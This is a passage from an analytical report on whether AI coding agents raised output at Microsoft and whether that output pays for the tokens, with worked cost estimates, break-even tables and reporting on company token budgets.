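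Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The control group's reviews changed in the same way, so Awan attributes this to a wider change in how people develop software. But some developers in the control group may have been using AI privately, in which case AI could be part of that change. The longer descriptions aren't clearly a benefit either, since an agent can write several paragraphs about a code change that needed one sentence.

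Evidence from companies is mixed. He and colleagues found that the rates of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) and of fixes after merging stayed flat as developers' output approached double its earlier level. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which found that organisations that used more AI delivered more software, but less stably. This is a correlation across organisations, and those that adopt AI fastest may take more risks in general. He and colleagues' result is the better guide to Microsoft because they followed one company over time, though they studied only that one.

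### Could the extra pull requests slow other engineers down?

Someone has to review the additional code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. So review didn't hold up the extra pull requests there, but it became less thorough.

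Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't report review load, defects, reverts or releases. The number of merged pull requests would rise whether Microsoft's reviewers kept up by reading each change more quickly or by working extra hours to review carefully.

Extra reviewing could also distort the 24%. On a hypothetical team of ten, everyone merges 2 pull requests a week. Five of them start using agents, which raises their combined output by 20%, or 2 pull requests a week. Two colleagues each spend an hour reviewing every pull request, so the extra reviewing takes 4 hours a week.

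Suppose all ten share this work equally, and each has 20 hours a week for their own code. Each then loses 2% of that time and merges about 2% fewer pull requests. Users and non-users lose the same share, so comparing them still shows a 20% gain. The comparison doesn't measure this loss, which reduces the team's gain to about 1.6 pull requests a week.

If the five non-users do all the extra reviewing, they lose 4% of their coding time. The forecast for the users then drops by 4%, so a true gain of 20% looks like 25%. The team again gains about 1.6 pull requests a week.

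At Microsoft, this load would have come from everyone who used an agent, not only those who started in the first week, so it would have grown through the spring as more people took up the tools. If this reduced non-users' output, the early adopters' gain would have seemed more lasting than it was.

The distortion is probably small. Turning 20% into 25% takes fairly generous assumptions, and agent users also review code. In the 2025 study of Copilot in the editor, engineers did more reviews in weeks when they used Copilot more. Microsoft already has the records to check. If reviewing is the problem, non-users who reviewed a lot of adopters' code should have merged less that spring than non-users who reviewed little of it.

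### Reasons to take the extra output seriously

A merged pull request is a much better measure than lines of code or commits, because it has passed automated checks and a colleague has usually approved it. The bottleneck that Chen and Stratton describe comes before the merge. They count pull requests that engineers submitted for review, while Microsoft counts only those merged within 28 days. Microsoft's gain was therefore measured after one of the stages where other gains shrank.

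How much a merge shows about the quality of the code depends on the review. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports on 25,264 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it. That developer may well have also given the agent the task, and so may have been less likely than a colleague to question the approach. A large company with formal review has more protection against this, but He and colleagues found that formal review can also become a quick approval.

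The other argument is that finished products take time. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so firms that adopted agents that winter had only a few months to finish a project. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose gradually after adoption, which fits a delay between writing code and releasing it. Even the smaller gain, in releases, was 29% for Claude Code users.

Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, gave further reasons in a post about an earlier version of their paper. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, which is useful but doesn't complete more features. Companies may also start by giving AI low-risk work, such as old bug reports, and move on to important features later. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits if managers believe they need better measures, but both explanations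 are reasonable.

Delay matters especially at Microsoft, where a change to Windows or Office can go through months of testing before most customers get it. The study's data end in April, too early to capture most of what happened to the code engineers merged that spring. By December, engineers had had more than seven months to ship that code or find faults in it, and Microsoft could check its own records to see how much of it they have since reverted or repaired.

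## Does the extra output pay for the tokens?

For most Microsoft engineers, the extra output probably pays for the tokens. Staff who shared their figures in August 2026 reported a median AI bill of about $300 a month, and a small part of a 24% gain would cover that. This is much less certain for the few who use many thousands of dollars of tokens a month.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues give cost as a reason for doing the study, but they report no spending by engineer or by tool. They conclude that whether the extra output justifies its cost is "a question of value, not throughput alone". Without spending figures, even their comparison of the two tools is hard to use. Copilot CLI's gain was about 2.2 times Claude Code's, but if it also cost 2.2 times as much per user, both tools gave the same extra output per dollar.

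### Why agents use so many tokens

A language model keeps no memory of earlier steps in a task, so the harness resends the conversation at each step, including opened files and error messages. The cost therefore grows faster than the number of steps.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000. Over 30 steps, the model processes about 1.5 million tokens, which cost about $7 at $5 per million. Over 60 steps, it processes 4.7 million, which cost about $24, more than three times as much for twice as many steps. Real bills grow more slowly, because providers charge less for cached text that the model has recently processed, and harnesses can shorten old parts of the conversation. But an engineer can also run several agents at once and pay for each.

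This is why companies' bills have risen while tokens have become cheaper. According to TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*, the price per token has fallen by roughly 98% since late 2022, yet companies' AI bills have tripled. If both figures describe the same companies, those companies now use about 150 times as many tokens as they did then.

The research firm Gartner forecasts that running a very large model will cost AI providers nearly 90% less in 2030 than in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*). Gartner doesn't expect companies' bills to fall with that cost, because agents need far more tokens per task and providers will keep some of the savings.

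For a while, customers on flat subscriptions didn't see these costs. The Indian Express cites a newsletter report that GitHub Copilot ran at "extremely negative gross margins" until GitHub began charging by usage in 2026.

### The Meta employee with 281 billion tokens

The study's one cost example comes from Fortune. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes an unofficial leaderboard of token use at Meta, where the top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that comes to $1,405,000, which matches Fortune's figure of "more than $1.4 million".

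The price is less certain. The $5 rate that Fortune attributes to the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's standard rate for input, the text given to a model. Output costs more. Longport's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* uses an average of $15 for input and output, which would make the bill $4.2 million. That is probably too high, because agents take in far more text than they produce. Caching could also bring the bill well below Fortune's figure. If nine-tenths of the tokens were cached input at a tenth of the usual price, and the rest were ordinary input, the bill would be about $267,000. Nobody outside Meta knows which models the employee used or what Meta paid for them.

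The top user's bill, whatever it was, is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer's token use costs. That user averaged about 108,000 tokens a second for a month, and Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours to climb the leaderboard. Total use on the dashboard was just over 60 trillion tokens. If that covers all 85,000 or so employees, the average was about 700 million tokens each, roughly 1/400 of the top user's total, which would cost about $3,500 at the same $5 rate.

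Some executives think very large token bills are worth paying. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens. If that engineer's work is worth the salary, $250,000 of tokens would have to make it 50% more valuable to break even. Huang gave no evidence that it does, and Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens.

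### What Microsoft spends

In July 2026, Microsoft said that every division would have a budget target for tokens. It gave no figures for the targets, but wrote in its internal guidelines that many engineers used hundreds to a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month, according to The Indian Express.

In August, 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reported on a memo from Jay Parikh, the executive vice president who runs CoreAI. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, often because an employer treats high use as a sign of productivity. Parikh told staff that the company's goal was instead "more impact per token", not simply fewer tokens. Making OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the default model was part of this effort, and Parikh wrote that moving work to OpenAI's models would give Microsoft "greater value from our token investment".

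Later that month, Business Insider analysed an internal spreadsheet in which employees share their pay and, starting this year, their AI use. Median AI use was about $300 over 28 days, according to Mint's *Forget salaries, Microsoft employees are revealing how much AI they use*, with $325 in Cloud + AI, $250 in Experiences and Devices, and $975 in CoreAI. One person in the customer and partner organisation reported $28,000.

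Only about 350 of Microsoft's 223,000 employees reported their AI spending, and not all of them were engineers. TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) reports that the tool they used to look up their spending was still in early testing. By then Microsoft had set budgets and changed the default model, so spending may have been higher during the study in the spring.

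In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that Microsoft executives had projected spending at least $1 billion a year on employees' use of Anthropic's models. Sina Finance's Chinese summary, *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026), attributes that figure to two people familiar with the spending, one of whom said Microsoft had since cut the budget by more than a third. The $1 billion covered Claude Code, Claude models inside Copilot and Claude Mythos, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. A Microsoft spokesperson said engineers could still choose other models.

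$1 billion a year is about $375 a month per person across all 223,000 employees. The average for engineers was probably much higher, since many employees don't write code.

The Information also reported that Microsoft had lowered the monthly spending limit per person in its Cloud and AI division from $100,000 to about $10,000 in most cases. Even the new limit is far above what most people use. If all of the division's roughly 60,000 employees reached it, they would spend $7.2 billion a year. The lower limit could still save a lot of money, because a few people can account for much of the bill: 600 people spending $50,000 a month each would add up to $360 million a year.

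None of these sources links the study to Microsoft's decisions. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention the end of most Claude Code licences only to explain why their data stop in April. The published accounts of the memo and the October cuts attribute both to cost and don't mention the study. The study's publication in July, a month before the memo, doesn't show that it led to the memo.

### A break-even calculation

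Suppose an engineer costs $25,000 a month, including benefits and overheads, and does work worth exactly that much. If 24% more merged pull requests meant 24% more value, the gain would be $6,000 a month. But some of that gain may not be real. If $v$ is the share that is real value and $T$ is the monthly token bill, the company's net gain in dollars is:

$$6000v - T$$

A bill of $2,000 therefore pays for itself only if at least a third of the gain is real. The table gives the net monthly gain for other bill sizes and other shares of the gain.

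| Monthly token bill | All of the gain is real | Half is real | A quarter is real | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | +$5,700 | +$2,700 | +$1,200 | 5% |
| $1,000 | +$5,000 | +$2,000 | +$500 | 17% |
| $2,000 | +$4,000 | +$1,000 | −$500 | 33% |
| $5,000 | +$1,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,500 | 83% |
| $10,000 | −$4,000 | −$7,000 | −$8,500 | Can't break even |

In Chen and Stratton's study, finished work grew at most about half as much as pull requests, so counting half of the extra pull requests as added output is a more sensible starting point than counting all of them. The share should be lower for engineers who spend much of their time on design or planning, because merging more code increases only part of what they contribute.

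The estimated 24% gain is also uncertain. It would be worth about $3,600 a month at the low end of its 95% interval and $8,400 at the high end. To cover a $2,000 monthly bill, 55% of the gain would have to be real at the low end and 24% at the high end. With the 20% estimate for March and April, the share would be 40%.

The result also depends heavily on local salaries, since tokens cost about the same everywhere. Where an engineer costs $8,000 a month, a 24% gain is worth $1,920, so a $2,000 token bill would lose money even if every extra pull request were as valuable as the others.

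To do this calculation properly, Microsoft would need the early adopters' average bill. The $300 median isn't a substitute, because the 24% gain is an average across the group and a median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend. If nine engineers each use $300 of tokens and a tenth uses $15,000, the median is $300 but the average is $1,770. Microsoft should also count only the extra spending. If an engineer used $200 of tokens a month in the editor before the rollout and $1,000 in total afterwards, the gain cost $800 a month.

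At the levels most Microsoft staff report, tokens are still much cheaper than engineers by this calculation. The headline of Angelo's article is that using AI costs more than paying people. Its main support is a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. His team does deep learning research, so its bill probably includes training models, which ordinary software engineers don't do.

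### What does the last dollar buy?

Even if tokens pay for themselves on average, a company can still spend too much on them. A spending cap affects only the last dollars someone would have spent, so the company needs to know what those dollars buy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point in an interview, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*. He said the "marginal cost of productivity improvement" has to match the marginal cost of the token, and warned against using the most powerful models for everyday problems.

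In this invented example, an engineer uses the best opportunities for an agent first:

| Spending in the month | Value it adds |
|---|---|
| First $500 | $3,000 |
| Next $500 | $1,500 |
| Next $1,000 | $900 |
| Next $2,000 | $600 |

The engineer spends $4,000 on tokens and produces $6,000 of value, a net gain of $2,000. The first $1,000 of tokens produces $4,500 of that value, and the other $3,000 produces only $1,500. If the company capped spending at $1,000, its net gain would be $3,500.

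The last dollars spent on tokens can also bring the largest return. The output gain was 15.0% with three days of agent use a week and 50.1% with five or more. Much of that difference probably comes from engineers coding on more days. If all of it came from the agents, it would be worth another $8,775 a month for an engineer who costs $25,000, a strong argument against a tight cap. Days of use are also a poor measure of spending, because one day might cost $2 and another $500.

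Some of the spending in the spring probably added nothing to output. One Microsoft engineer, for example, admitted in *The Pulse* to using AI to prototype features they never meant to build. The company could cut that kind of use without losing any output.

The same question applies to choosing a cheaper model, and the answer depends on more than the price per token. An engineer who costs $25,000 a month costs roughly $150 an hour. If a cheaper model saves $5 on a task but makes mistakes that take the engineer ten minutes to fix, the company loses about $20. If it does the task equally well, as it often will for simple jobs, the company saves the $5.

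Microsoft could measure what additional spending on tokens produces by randomly giving several thousand engineers monthly caps of $1,000, $3,000 or $10,000 and comparing how much work their teams finish over six months. Everyone on a team would ideally have the same cap, since colleagues could otherwise run agents for each other. If teams with the $3,000 cap finished as much as teams with the $10,000 cap, the extra spending would have been wasted.

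The company may already have the data for a rougher test. According to Sina Finance, executives can now see each employee's daily AI use and which models they choose in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft could compare the change in output among Cloud and AI engineers who regularly spent more than $10,000 a month before the limit fell with the change among engineers who spent slightly less. It would need several months of earlier spending data, because an engineer would probably have merged less after one unusually busy month anyway.
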